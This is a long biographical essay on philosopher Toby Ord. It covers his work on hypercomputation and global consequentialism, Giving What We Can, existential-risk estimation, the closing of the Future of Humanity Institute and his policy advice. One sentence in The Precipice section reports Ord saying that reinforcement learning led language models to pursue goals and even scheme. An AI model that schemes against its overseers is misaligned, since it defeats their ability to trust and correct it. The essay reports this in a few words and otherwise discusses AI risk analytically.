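# Toby Ord's career, from computer science in Melbourne to AI governance research at Oxford

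## From computer science in Melbourne to moral philosophy at Oxford, to 2009

Toby Ord (born 1979) is an Australian philosopher at the University of Oxford who works on how people can do the most good and on what might cut humanity's future short. He studied computer science in Melbourne and then moral philosophy at Oxford, where in 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. That work made him one of the founders of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others. At Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute he wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential). He is now a Senior Researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, according to its *Dr Toby Ord*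 page.

Ord took a BSc with honours and a BA at Melbourne between 1997 and 2002, then a BPhil and a DPhil at Oxford between 2003 and 2009, according to Oxford's philosophy faculty.

### Hypercomputation

Ord wrote most of *Hypercomputation* (2002) as an honours thesis in Melbourne's computer science department, supervised by Harald Søndergaard. In the acknowledgements, he thanks Søndergaard for keeping him focused when he tried to take on too much. He also thanks Jack Copeland, a philosopher who had published several papers on Alan Turing's ideas in the late 1990s, for introducing him to the subject and taking his new ideas seriously.

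Hypercomputation is the study of imagined machines that could compute things no Turing machine can. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has an unlimited tape divided into squares, with one symbol on each, and a head that scans one square at a time. At each step, the machine's current state and the symbol under the head determine which instruction applies from a finite list. The instruction specifies which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. When no instruction applies, the machine halts, and the contents of the tape are the output.

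In 1936 Turing proved that no Turing machine can determine, for every machine and every input, whether the machine will halt. Suppose such a machine, H, existed. It could be used to build another machine, D, which takes the description of any machine and uses H to find out whether that machine halts when given its own description as input. D then runs forever if that machine halts, and halts if it doesn't. Given its own description, D would halt if and only if it did not halt, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. A Turing machine can still simulate another machine and report if it halts, but some machines never halt, and simulating one for any finite time cannot prove that it never will.

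An accelerated Turing machine gets round this by completing infinitely many steps in a finite time. Ord traces the underlying idea to Bertrand Russell and others in the early 20th century, and credits Copeland with applying it to Turing machines in detail. The machine takes one unit of time over its first step, half a unit over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on. After n steps, 2 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ units have elapsed, which is always less than 2, so by time 2 the machine has completed infinitely many steps. To solve the halting problem, it writes a 0 on the first square of its tape and simulates the machine in question, changing the 0 to a 1 if that machine halts. At time 2, the square shows whether the simulated machine ever halts.

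This seems to contradict Turing's proof, and Karl Svozil argued that it does. Ord answers that the proof requires a machine that establishes that something runs forever *and then halts*. The accelerated machine gives the answer "never" only by running forever itself while somebody outside reads the square, so nobody can turn it into the self-contradicting D. Another problem is that if the program flips a square between 0 and 1 without end, that square has no sensible value at time 2. Ord protects the answer square by letting it change only once, but he admits that the problem remains for the rest of the tape.

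The thesis surveys ten machines, three of them Ord's own, and compares the resources that give them their extra power. Six rely on information that no Turing machine could generate. The oldest of these is Turing's "oracle" machine of 1939, which can look up whether any number belongs to some fixed set. A seventh has infinitely many internal states, which amounts to an infinitely long program. The accelerated machine and a more powerful variant perform infinitely many steps. The last follows many branches of a computation under a "fairness" rule, so no available option is passed over forever.

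Ord's larger claim is that the limits of computation depend on physics. Turing analyzed what a mathematician could work out with unlimited paper and patience but no insight. Ord complains that many later writers stretched this analysis into a claim about every possible machine, which no mathematical proof supports. Whether some natural process can compute something a Turing machine can't is a fact about the universe. He takes the same view of Kurt Gödel's theorem that no consistent formal system can prove all the truths of arithmetic. A formal system in Gödel's sense is one that a Turing machine could run, so Ord writes that "what we can mathematically prove depends on physics."

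The main objection is that nobody knows of a physical process that could compute what a Turing machine cannot, and Ord's own chapter on resources provides much of the evidence. An accelerating tape head would soon have to move faster than light. Shrinking the distances instead would require unlimited precision, which quantum mechanics appears to rule out. Radioactive decay does produce sequences that almost certainly lie beyond any Turing machine, but they are random, so they can't be used to answer questions of interest. The more promising proposals come from general relativity. Mark Hogarth argued that certain exotic space-times would let an observer watch a computer finish infinitely many steps in a finite time, and Gábor Etesi and István Németi suggested that the surroundings of a rotating, electrically charged black hole might be such a place.

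Ord does not decide whether anyone could build a hypermachine, but he says that past failure to find a method is poor evidence that none exists. That is logically correct, but it leaves him with a possibility that mathematics does not rule out, which is much weaker than one that physics supports. He also points out that confirming all of the machine's answers would take as much computing power as producing them, so trust in it would have to rest on the physical theory behind it.

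Ord kept writing about the subject after he left Melbourne. His list of works, *Research*, includes further papers on it from 2005, 2006 and 2009. He drew on his computer science training again in his later work on AI.

### The move to ethics and what the records show

An older biography, the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Toby Ord*, says that Ord changed subject at the end of his first degree. It quotes him as explaining that he knew by then that he wanted to make "a large positive difference in the world", and that studying ethics seemed likely to help. The title page of *Hypercomputation* fits this account, since it already gives Melbourne's philosophy department as his address.

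The Oxford philosophy faculty's list of degrees gives no colleges. Biographical notes say Ord studied at Balliol and Christ Church but don't match either college to a degree. The Brain Preservation Foundation adds that Balliol kept him on as a junior research fellow after he submitted his doctorate. Oxford's catalogue entry for the doctoral thesis, *Beyond Action*, has places for two supervisors, and the biographical notes identify them as the moral philosophers John Broome and Derek Parfit. Ord's writing from those years is consistent with this. In a 2008 conference paper, he starts from Parfit's version of consequentialism and uses an analysis of "ought" from an unpublished manuscript by Broome.

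### From a way of deciding to a theory of everything

Consequentialism is the view that what matters morally is how good the outcomes are. Ord (2005) used his BPhil thesis, *Consequentialism and decision procedures*, to address critics' frequent objection that the theory defeats itself. The objection is that a person who tries to apply the theory may predictably bring about worse outcomes than someone who follows another morality. For example, a swimmer may drown because a bystander stops to add up the costs and benefits of a rescue.

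Many consequentialists reply that the charge confuses a standard of rightness with a way of deciding. By their standard, the right act is the one with the best outcome, but it does not follow that people should decide by calculating outcomes. They should decide in whatever way leads to the best results, which may be by habit or a firm rule. Ord observed that most texts mention this reply only in a small note, although it might mean that a consequentialist should give up calculation altogether.

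The DPhil thesis, *Beyond Action* (2009), begins from that reply. For it to work, a consequentialist needs a way to assess motives and ways of deciding, and Ord argues that neither of the two familiar versions of the theory can do this properly. *How to be a consequentialist about everything* (Ord, 2008) defines act-consequentialism as the view that an act is right if and only if it would lead to a better outcome than any available alternative, which covers only acts. Rule-consequentialists first find the set of rules whose widespread adoption would have the best results, and then count an act as right if it complies with those rules. They can assess rules, but they no longer judge acts by their own consequences, so a truthful answer that gets someone killed could count as right because a rule against lying does good in general.

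Ord's alternative is global consequentialism, the view that one should assess everything by its outcomes, including motives, rules and ways of deciding as well as acts. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick had already judged motives or character by their effects. Parfit wrote in 1984 that consequentialism covers even the climate and the colour of our eyes, and Philip Pettit and Michael Smith gave the view its name. The more recent advocates had mostly sketched it in a few paragraphs, and Ord set out to supply the details.

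The best motives for Jane to have may not be the best motives for her to aspire to, or to instil in somebody else. Ord therefore assesses a thing only in a stated role. On his initial formula, x is better than y in a role if the outcome with x in that role would be better than the outcome with y in it. He then finds that the formula fails for the role of "happening", when the Holocaust is compared with a scratch of the finger that Ord never in fact made. The world in which the Holocaust happens is the actual world. The world in which he scratches his finger is the actual world, Holocaust included, plus a pointless scratch. The formula therefore ranks the scratch as worse than the Holocaust. The mistake is to compare two things that are not alternatives, since the Holocaust fills the role whether or not the scratch does. Ord fixes this by allowing the comparison only where, if either thing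 were in the role, the other would not be.

The theory lets people judge an act and its motive differently. Suppose that people who are deeply reluctant to lie do more good over a lifetime than people who lie whenever it seems useful. That reluctance is then among the best motives to have, even if it sometimes leads them to tell a harmful truth. A global consequentialist can call the motive one of the best and the act wrong, and see no contradiction.

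Ord also hopes this will narrow the gap with the other two great traditions in ethics: deontology, which treats morality as a system of rules for conduct, and virtue ethics, which treats it as living out virtues such as honesty and loyalty. A global consequentialist can take firm rules and good character seriously, and explain their importance by the good they have done. Few deontologists will be fully satisfied by that, because honesty would still lose its importance if the results turned out differently.

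The most discussed objection is that only acts can be right or wrong. Ord shared the thesis on Felicifia, a utilitarian web forum, in September 2009, and the thread, *My Doctoral Thesis* (2009), includes a version of the objection from the philosopher Richard Chappell. Chappell argued that people have reasons to act, and may have reasons to want a temperate climate, but the climate itself has no reasons to be temperate, so "right" does not apply to it as it does to an act. Chappell was willing to call motives and climates "best", but in the 2012 paper *Fittingness* again cast doubt on the idea that acts and eye colours are on a par.

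Ord had already given an answer in 2008, based on ordinary speech. People say "You ought to be more considerate" and "She ought to know her times tables by now", and neither sentence names an act. The word "ought" needs a verb after it, and since most verbs describe actions, philosophers came to think that obligations must concern actions. But "know", "have" and "believe" are verbs that describe states. Ord still left open whether "right" extends beyond acts, and said that if it doesn't, one can assess everything as better or worse and keep "right" for acts alone. In a later reply, which a member of the forum quoted, he said that his main claim was that global consequentialism is true, and that he did not mind if it was "trivially true".

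The examples from ordinary speech are weaker than they look, since "Mothers ought to have equal rights" may just be a short way of saying what legislators ought to do. This makes little practical difference, because the advice to choose one's motives and ways of deciding by their results holds on either reading. A harder practical question is when to stop calculating. Answering it seems to take some calculation, since, as another member of the Felicifia thread pointed out, a rescuer who dives in without thinking may miss the lifejacket lying nearby.

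Ord told the forum that he hoped to publish the thesis. His list of works still lists it only as a thesis, and neither of the two books listed is a version of it.

### The reversal test

Judging things by their outcomes depends heavily on how well people judge those outcomes, and Ord was studying the flaws in that judgment at the same time. His speaker's biography for the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* lists techniques for overcoming bias in ethical decisions among his interests. The best known of these comes from a paper he wrote with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the institute.

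In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They cite a study of Californian electricity customers, who chose between six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers who already had reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58.3% preferred to keep their service and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

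Their main example is a medically safe way of raising human intelligence. Many people expect that the results would be bad on balance, because cleverer people might get bored more quickly or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord then ask whether a safe way of *lowering* intelligence would have good results. Most people who reject the increase would also reject the decrease, which commits them to thinking that human intelligence is already at a point where a change in either direction makes things worse. That might be true, but it would be surprising, and they need to explain why. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias. The argument covers only the consequences of enhancement, and Bostrom and Ord leave open whether there are other moral objections.

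A preference for the status quo sometimes has a good explanation. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, gives the example of the United States and the metric system, where the cost of switching might outweigh the gain. Bostrom and Ord treat such a preference as an error unless something else justifies it, but Nebel argues that even without such a justification, it can be rational to favour valuable things that already exist. When Coca-Cola replaced its old formula in 1985, customers objected to losing it even though the new drink had done much better in blind taste tests. On Nebel's view, such people need not be confused, because someone could reasonably want to keep the present state of affairs without being able to show that it is the best available.

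This weakens the inference from "prefers the status quo" to "is making a mistake" more than it weakens the test, which Nebel accepts as a fallible guide. It also seems to have less force for intelligence than for a drink that disappears from the shops, unless people would lose something valuable by becoming cleverer. Some opponents of enhancement believe they would, and the reversed question at least prompts them to say what the loss would be. Steve Clarke (2016) accepts a modified version of the test but argues that it is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord supposed, and that they overlooked one way of meeting the burden of proof.

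## Giving What We Can and the Future of Humanity Institute, 2009 to 2024

After his junior research fellowship at Balliol, Ord became a James Martin research fellow in Oxford's Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, the title in his author's note for Disease Control Priorities, a reference work on global health. He was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from 2014 and a senior research fellow from 2019 until the institute closed in 2024.

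Ord's connection with FHI began earlier than those dates suggest. Bostrom founded the institute in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, and Ord and Bostrom wrote the reversal test paper together the following year. A draft paper from 2008 gives FHI as Ord's address. The Brain Preservation Foundation lists positions at FHI and at the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics alongside his Balliol fellowship. Even the Future Technology programme, which began in 2011, was partly a way of funding FHI. It brought the institute £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by Anders Sandberg (2024), who joined FHI in 2006 and often wrote with Ord.

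### Giving What We Can

As a graduate student, Ord realised how much good he could do by donating much of his income over his career to help people in the poorest countries. As he thought about it, he increasingly wanted an organisation that would help others do the same, he recalls in *Broad Timelines* (2026). He launched Giving What We Can in November 2009 with William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, and Bernadette Young, Ord's wife, who was then training as a doctor. Early members included Peter Singer, the philosopher whose ideas had inspired Ord, and the development economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster, according to Giving What We Can.

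Ord set himself a stricter rule than the society's 10% pledge. He decided to live on £20,000 a year and give away everything above that. A year later he lowered the cap to £18,000 and let it rise with inflation. By December 2019 he had given £106,000, or 28% of his income. In 2010 he had expected to give about £1 million over his career, so his yearly donations would have to rise steeply to reach that total.

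The society began with 23 members and had 64 within a year. Its published totals since then are hard to reconcile:

| Source | Date | Members | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving What We Can, history page | undated | 9,602 | over $378 million donated |
| Giving What We Can, 15th anniversary post | 2024 | nearly 10,000 | over $250 million donated |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, biography of Ord | undated | 8,000 | over $300 million donated |
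| Ord, *Broad Timelines* | 2026 | over 10,000 | not given |

The history page gives a much higher total than the anniversary post for a similar number of members, so the two presumably count different things. The OECD's biography of Ord gives a much larger figure of over $1.5 billion, but that is money pledged. The first 64 members had pledged $21 million in total, about $330,000 each, which makes sense only as an estimate of their lifetime giving.

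Ord writes that the members together have thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. The donation totals make that plausible in terms of money, but the comparison counts all of the members' donations as due to the society, including any they would have made without it.

Giving What We Can became one of the founding organisations of effective altruism. In 2011 it came under a new umbrella charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, along with the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, and Ord served as a trustee of both. He first worked on poverty, but over the next decade he and much of the movement came to believe that protecting humanity's long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, a view called longtermism.

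One of the main criticisms of the movement concerns that shift. In *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future*, nescio13 asked whether effective altruism had also helped push humanity towards mass extinction. The piece appeared in November 2026, after the AI company Anthropic went public and made a great deal of new charitable money available. Some evidence supports the charge. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Jan Leike, a former FHI researcher, helped create the method of training on human feedback that now underlies every major language model. Sam Altman, who later ran OpenAI, was an early admirer of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on AI. Defenders can reply that large companies had their own reasons to build such systems, and that the movement supplied many of the people now working to make them safe. It is very hard to establish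 how much effective altruists sped up AI development. The objection doesn't apply to the giving pledge, since nescio13 opposes only longtermism and wishes the charitable side well.

The movement's reputation also suffered in 2022, when the cryptocurrency business of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its largest donors, collapsed in fraud. Ough reports that Ord was apparently one of the few people around FHI who had been reluctant to get involved with Bankman-Fried.

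### How far to trust a tiny probability

Ord's work on existential risk began with a question about evidence. When a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, what should its readers believe? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, answer that the report gives the probability only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the argument's being sound. Then:

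P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The report gives P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, as one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does, the possibility of a flaw adds a one in a million chance of catastrophe. The total is then about a thousand times higher than the published estimate.

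The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They sort errors into theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through an error of calculation, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

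Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Ord and colleagues supposed, for illustration, that society would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued for a figure that low. They concluded that the safety report should not be treated as final. They published the paper in the *Journal of Risk Research* in March 2010.

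Doubt about an argument can lower a middling risk estimate as easily as raise it, but when the published figure is close to zero, almost any other figure is higher. Ord and his colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid every action that can't be proven safe. No one can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. They also apply the argument to themselves. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% is enough to raise the estimate to about one in ten million.

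The weak point is P(X|not A), which hardly anyone knows how to estimate. If it is one in a million in the example above, the total falls to about two in a billion, and the correction hardly matters. An earlier American collider shows the difficulty. It had run for five years when Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark found a gap in its safety case. The case relied on the fact that Earth had survived natural collisions of the same kind, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion a year, so the safety case's conclusion held despite the flaw.

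The practical advice holds up better than any particular number. Ord and colleagues recommend making several independent arguments, so that if one fails, another still supports an upper limit on the risk. They praise a study of black holes at the LHC for arguing that such black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would be unable to shed their electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong, old stars would already show the damage.

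### What 200,000 years of survival can prove

Ord also faced the problem that Tegmark and Bostrom had found when he tried to measure the risk of extinction from natural causes. A list of known hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, would leave out the unknown ones. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) instead used how long humanity has survived, which reflects all natural hazards, known and unknown.

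They assume a constant yearly extinction rate, μ, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the real rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 the chance would be about one in ten, which makes that a reasonable but less secure upper limit. If the count starts at the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the second limit falls to 1 in 870,000.

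The obvious objection is survivorship bias. Only a species that has lasted long enough to develop science can ask the question, so a long record might reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if extinction were very likely each year, most species that survived to develop science would have done so unusually fast, so their records would be short. In their simplest model, the bias changes the limits by at most a factor of two.

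The reply fails if science cannot appear in less than about 200,000 years, because every species that asks the question will then have a long history, whatever the risk. Ord and his co-authors find this implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Other evidence also fits the limits, such as the survival of *Homo erectus* for over 1.7 million years. By one estimate, large volcanic eruptions occur every 17,000 years, more often than the strictest reading of the limit might allow, but people in South Africa seem to have thrived through an enormous one 74,000 years ago.

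The method can't measure dangers that earlier humans never faced, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offer a rougher comparison for those. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If just one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was more than four times the 1 in 14,000 limit. Kennedy's odds were a guess and the one in a thousand is an assumption, so this is much weaker evidence than the fossil record. But the comparison does make it reasonable to look for the largest risks among human inventions.

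### *The Precipice*

Ord published *The Precipice* in March 2020, as the first Covid lockdowns began. He had hesitated to start it because he thought human-level AI might arrive too soon for a book to be useful.

He estimated a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. Besides extinction, this included outcomes such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The largest risk was AI that does not share human values, at 1 in 10, followed by engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. He put nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. His estimate for nuclear war was so low partly because there was no known way for a war with existing arsenals to kill everyone.

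The AI figure starts from what Ord took to be the overall view of experts, that AI had about a one in two chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within a century. His estimate of 1 in 10 then implies about a one in five chance that such AI would end in catastrophe. That one in five chance rests on Ord's judgment of how hard the systems would be to control, and there are no past cases to check it against. He warned readers not to treat his numbers as objective or precise, since he meant them only to show "the right order of magnitude".

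Critics have called Ord's risk estimates both too low and too high. On the forum LessWrong, people used to much gloomier forecasts asked *Why is Toby Ord's likelihood of human extinction due to AI so low?*, and one answer was that Ord is closer to mainstream opinion than the gloomiest researchers are. Others think he greatly exaggerates the danger of the present century. Ord anticipated some of this in the book, where he says that a 1 in 100 risk from AI would still make it a key global priority. That is a good defence of treating AI as a priority, but a weaker defence of his estimate of total risk. Without AI, the total would drop from 1 in 6 to roughly 1 in 14, so anyone who rejects the AI estimate should reject most of the total too.

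*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* raises a different concern, that readers may anchor on the numbers and forget the caveats. This seems right, because "1 in 6" is much easier to remember than the reasoning behind it. *Probing the Improbable* doesn't support the estimate either. Doubts about an argument push a risk estimate of one in a billion up, but they could push an estimate of 1 in 10 either way.

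Ord returned to the estimates in a talk in February 2024, *The Precipice Revisited*. He said that none had moved far, given how heavily he had rounded them, but he did say which way some had gone:

- **Climate change: down.** Emissions were no longer heading for the worst scenario. Scientists had also narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C.
- **Nuclear war: up.** Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in two years, and a foundation that had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear risk had pulled out.
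- **Pandemics: mixed.** Scientists had produced Covid vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten. Governments had spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and risky research on pathogens went on much as before.
- **AI: mixed.** Governments were taking the danger seriously, but the largest technology companies had begun to race each other. The leading systems were now language models, which had learned a great deal about human values from human writing and did not pursue goals of their own by default.

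The last of those reassurances soon weakened. In a November 2025 interview, Ord discussed how reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that succeed at a task, had led language models to begin pursuing goals and even scheming. The summary in Metacast's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025) gives no new probability.

### Other work at the institute

Ord published a second book in 2020, *Moral Uncertainty*, with MacAskill and the philosopher Krister Bykvist. It concerns what people should do when they are unsure which moral theory is right. The three favour weighing each theory's verdict by how likely the theory is to be true. This is difficult because different theories have no common scale for how much is at stake, a problem that Ord and MacAskill also took up in a paper with Owen Cotton-Barratt, according to the University of Oxford.

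Ord had already worked with Cotton-Barratt on the definition of existential risk. They defined it in terms of the expected value of the future, which let them describe an opposite, "existential hope", for events that make the future much better than expected. He also wrote with Sandberg and the engineer Eric Drexler about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of other civilisations.

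### The end of the institute

Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff and more money than it could spend. In 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy had given it £13.3 million, part of what was then the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history. Limits on hiring left much of that money unspent. In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

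In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty. Sandberg more bluntly describes "gradual suffocation". His best example is a small grant that took 308 emails to reach the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

Oxford has said very little about why it closed the institute. It told Ough that it regularly reviews how best to organise its research and had made the decision after such a review. It acknowledged FHI's "important contribution" and expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work. Bostrom says the university told him, more specifically, that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI.

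Some of the sharpest criticism of FHI came from former staff. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In his 2021 resignation letter, Cotton-Barratt criticized Bostrom for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. The Global Priorities Institute, which studied similarly large questions in a more conventional academic style, was still running in the same faculty when FHI closed. This suggests that FHI's problems had more to do with how it worked than with what it studied.

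Outside critics were more concerned with Bostrom's views. In January 2023 he published a 1996 email of his that contained a racist claim about intelligence and a racial slur, after learning that the writer Émile P. Torres had found it. He apologised, but Torres and others took the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism. The university suspended Bostrom and investigated, then told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere. Bostrom says officials told him the email played no part in the institute's closure, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

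Most of the detailed testimony comes from FHI's side. Sandberg admits his history is not unbiased, the faculty's chair declined to speak to Ough, and Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest donor, gives money to the magazine that published Ough's article. The freeze and the closure are well documented, but the faculty's reasons for them are not.

Ord organised what the staff called the Future of Humanity Institute's wake at an Oxford pub. In his eulogy he said that its closure had been "overdetermined", and that it had far outlasted its initial three years of funding. He added that perhaps nothing would replace it, and that perhaps that was all right. Afterwards he put the closing statement on the institute's website. His next post was in AI governance, also at Oxford.

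## Advice to health bodies, governments and the United Nations since 2012

Ord's biographies name some powerful institutions among those he has advised. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists the United Nations, the World Health Organization (WHO), the OECD and the UK Prime Minister's Office. An older publisher's note on Google Play adds the AI company DeepMind, the World Bank, the World Economic Forum and the US National Intelligence Council. Neither gives a date, a post or a subject, and "advised" could mean anything from years on a committee to a single meeting. Documents back up some of these claims much better than others:

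| Body | What documents show | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| WHO | A place in the group that wrote a 2014 report on health coverage | Committee membership, joint report |
| World Bank | A committee seat and a chapter for a reference work that the Bank published | Committee membership, signed chapter |
| UK government | A chapter in the Chief Scientific Adviser's 2014 report | Signed chapter |
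| UK Parliament | A submission to a House of Lords inquiry | Written evidence, not oral |
| United Nations | An essay in the *Human Development Report 2020* | Signed essay |
| DeepMind | A joint paper on game theory in 2018 | Joint research; the advice is a bare claim |
| Prime Minister's Office, OECD, World Economic Forum, US National Intelligence Council | Biographical notes only | Bare claim |

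### Health: how much good a budget can do

Ord began his policy work on health in 2012. That year he wrote a response to a paper on infectious disease for the Copenhagen Consensus Center, which compares ways of spending aid money, and an essay for the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington. In 2013 the think tank published a version of the essay separately as *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*.

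The essay opens by comparing two ways of spending $40,000 on blindness. The money could train one guide dog and its owner in the United States, or pay for more than 2,000 operations in Africa to reverse the effects of trachoma, an eye infection, at under $20 per patient cured. If people matter equally, the operations do over 2,000 times as much good.

Ord compares treatments for different conditions using a common unit, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). DALYs are the years of life lost to a condition plus the years lived with a disability multiplied by its severity. Deafness has a severity of 33.3%, so someone who spends ten years deaf and then dies five years early loses 5 + (10 × 33.3%) = 8.33 DALYs. Averting one DALY is roughly the same as gaining one year of healthy life.

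Ord then compares five ways of spending money on HIV and AIDS, using estimates from the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities*. Surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer that can accompany AIDS, gains 0.02 healthy years per $1,000, or about a week. Antiretroviral drugs gain about one year, 50 times as much. Preventing a mother from passing on the virus in pregnancy gains about five. Distributing condoms is about twice as effective again, and educating high-risk groups such as sex workers is about twice as effective as distributing condoms and 1,400 times as effective as the surgery. The book's 108 interventions range from 0.02 to 300 healthy years per $1,000, with a median of 5, so moving money from the median intervention to the best would do about 60 times as much good.

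These figures are rough, and the highest estimates in any such list tend to be too high. Ord accepts that the true spread may be smaller. He points out that if the best interventions were ten times worse than they look and the worst ten times better, a factor of 150 would remain. He also cites the eradication of smallpox, which cost about $1.5 billion and has saved more than 100 million lives, at under $15 each. This example shows how cheap success can be, but the programme's funders could not be sure beforehand that it would succeed.

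Many people object that the largest total gain in health may not be the fairest. Ord agrees that treating a million people in a fairly affluent city may be worse than treating a million spread between the city and the poorer countryside. But he denies that this unfairness removes 99% of the value, as a bad choice of intervention can. He also distinguishes his method from cost-benefit analysis, which measures benefits by what people would pay for them and so favours the rich.

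His reply works when one option is a hundred times better than another. It is less helpful when the gap is small or when disadvantage causes the gap. Patients in remote villages, for example, often cost more to reach, so a health service that always spent its money where it did the most good would keep leaving them until last.

### The WHO report on fair choices

In 2012 the WHO set up a Consultative Group on Equity, after more than seventy countries had asked for its advice on moving towards universal health coverage. According to LSE's *Making fair choices on the path to universal health coverage*, much of the WHO's earlier advice had stressed cost-effectiveness alone. The group's 18 members included philosophers, economists, doctors and health policy experts.

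Its report, *Making fair choices on the path to universal health coverage* (2014), starts from the fact that a country can widen coverage by adding services, including more people or reducing what patients pay themselves. It can rarely afford all three at once. Three of the group's members, Voorhoeve, Ottersen and Norheim (2016), summarised the principles behind its advice. Coverage should follow need, with extra weight for the worse off. One aim should be the greatest total improvement in health. People should contribute according to their ability to pay, whatever their need.

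The group recommended the following order:

1. Sort services into high, medium and low priority, according to cost-effectiveness, benefit to the worse off and protection from ruinous medical bills.
2. Extend the high-priority services to everyone before expanding the rest. Abolish fees for them and raise the money through compulsory payments in advance that rise with income.
3. While doing this, make sure that disadvantaged groups, often the poor and people in rural areas, are not left behind.

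The group also considered some trade-offs unacceptable, including extending coverage to well-off groups before worse-off ones when the costs and benefits are not vastly different. This leaves room for Ord's argument, since a vast difference in benefit could still justify serving the better-off first.

Ord was a full member of the group, whose two lead authors were Trygve Ottersen and Ole Norheim, according to the member list they and their colleagues published. The report doesn't identify his individual contribution. He and Norheim also sat on the advisory committee for the third edition of *Disease Control Priorities* (DCP3), according to DCP3's page on *Making Fair Choices*. The World Bank published that edition, which includes a chapter Ord co-wrote. This is the best-documented connection supporting the claim that he advised the Bank.

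### The British government and extreme risks

In 2014 Mark Walport, the UK government's Chief Scientific Adviser, devoted his annual report to innovation and risk. Ord and Nick Beckstead, who was then also at Oxford, contributed a chapter on technologies that might threaten humanity's survival, *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014). According to a note in the volume, the chapters don't represent government policy.

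Beckstead and Ord's most concrete example is mousepox, a virus that does not normally kill mice. In 2001 Australian researchers modifying the virus accidentally raised its fatality rate to 60%, even among mice that were immune to the original. By 2003 another team had reached 100%, though it also found treatments. Beckstead and Ord feared that a small group might one day do something similar with a human disease.

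Beckstead and Ord were more tentative about AI. In a 2012 survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome from human-level machine intelligence at 8%. But only 29 people replied, and expertise in building AI does not necessarily extend to forecasting its effects. A panel of about 20 leading AI researchers had dismissed the more radical fears in 2009 without explaining why. Beckstead and Ord concluded that nobody could rule out a real danger, and asked the government to include long-term AI risk when it scanned for future threats.

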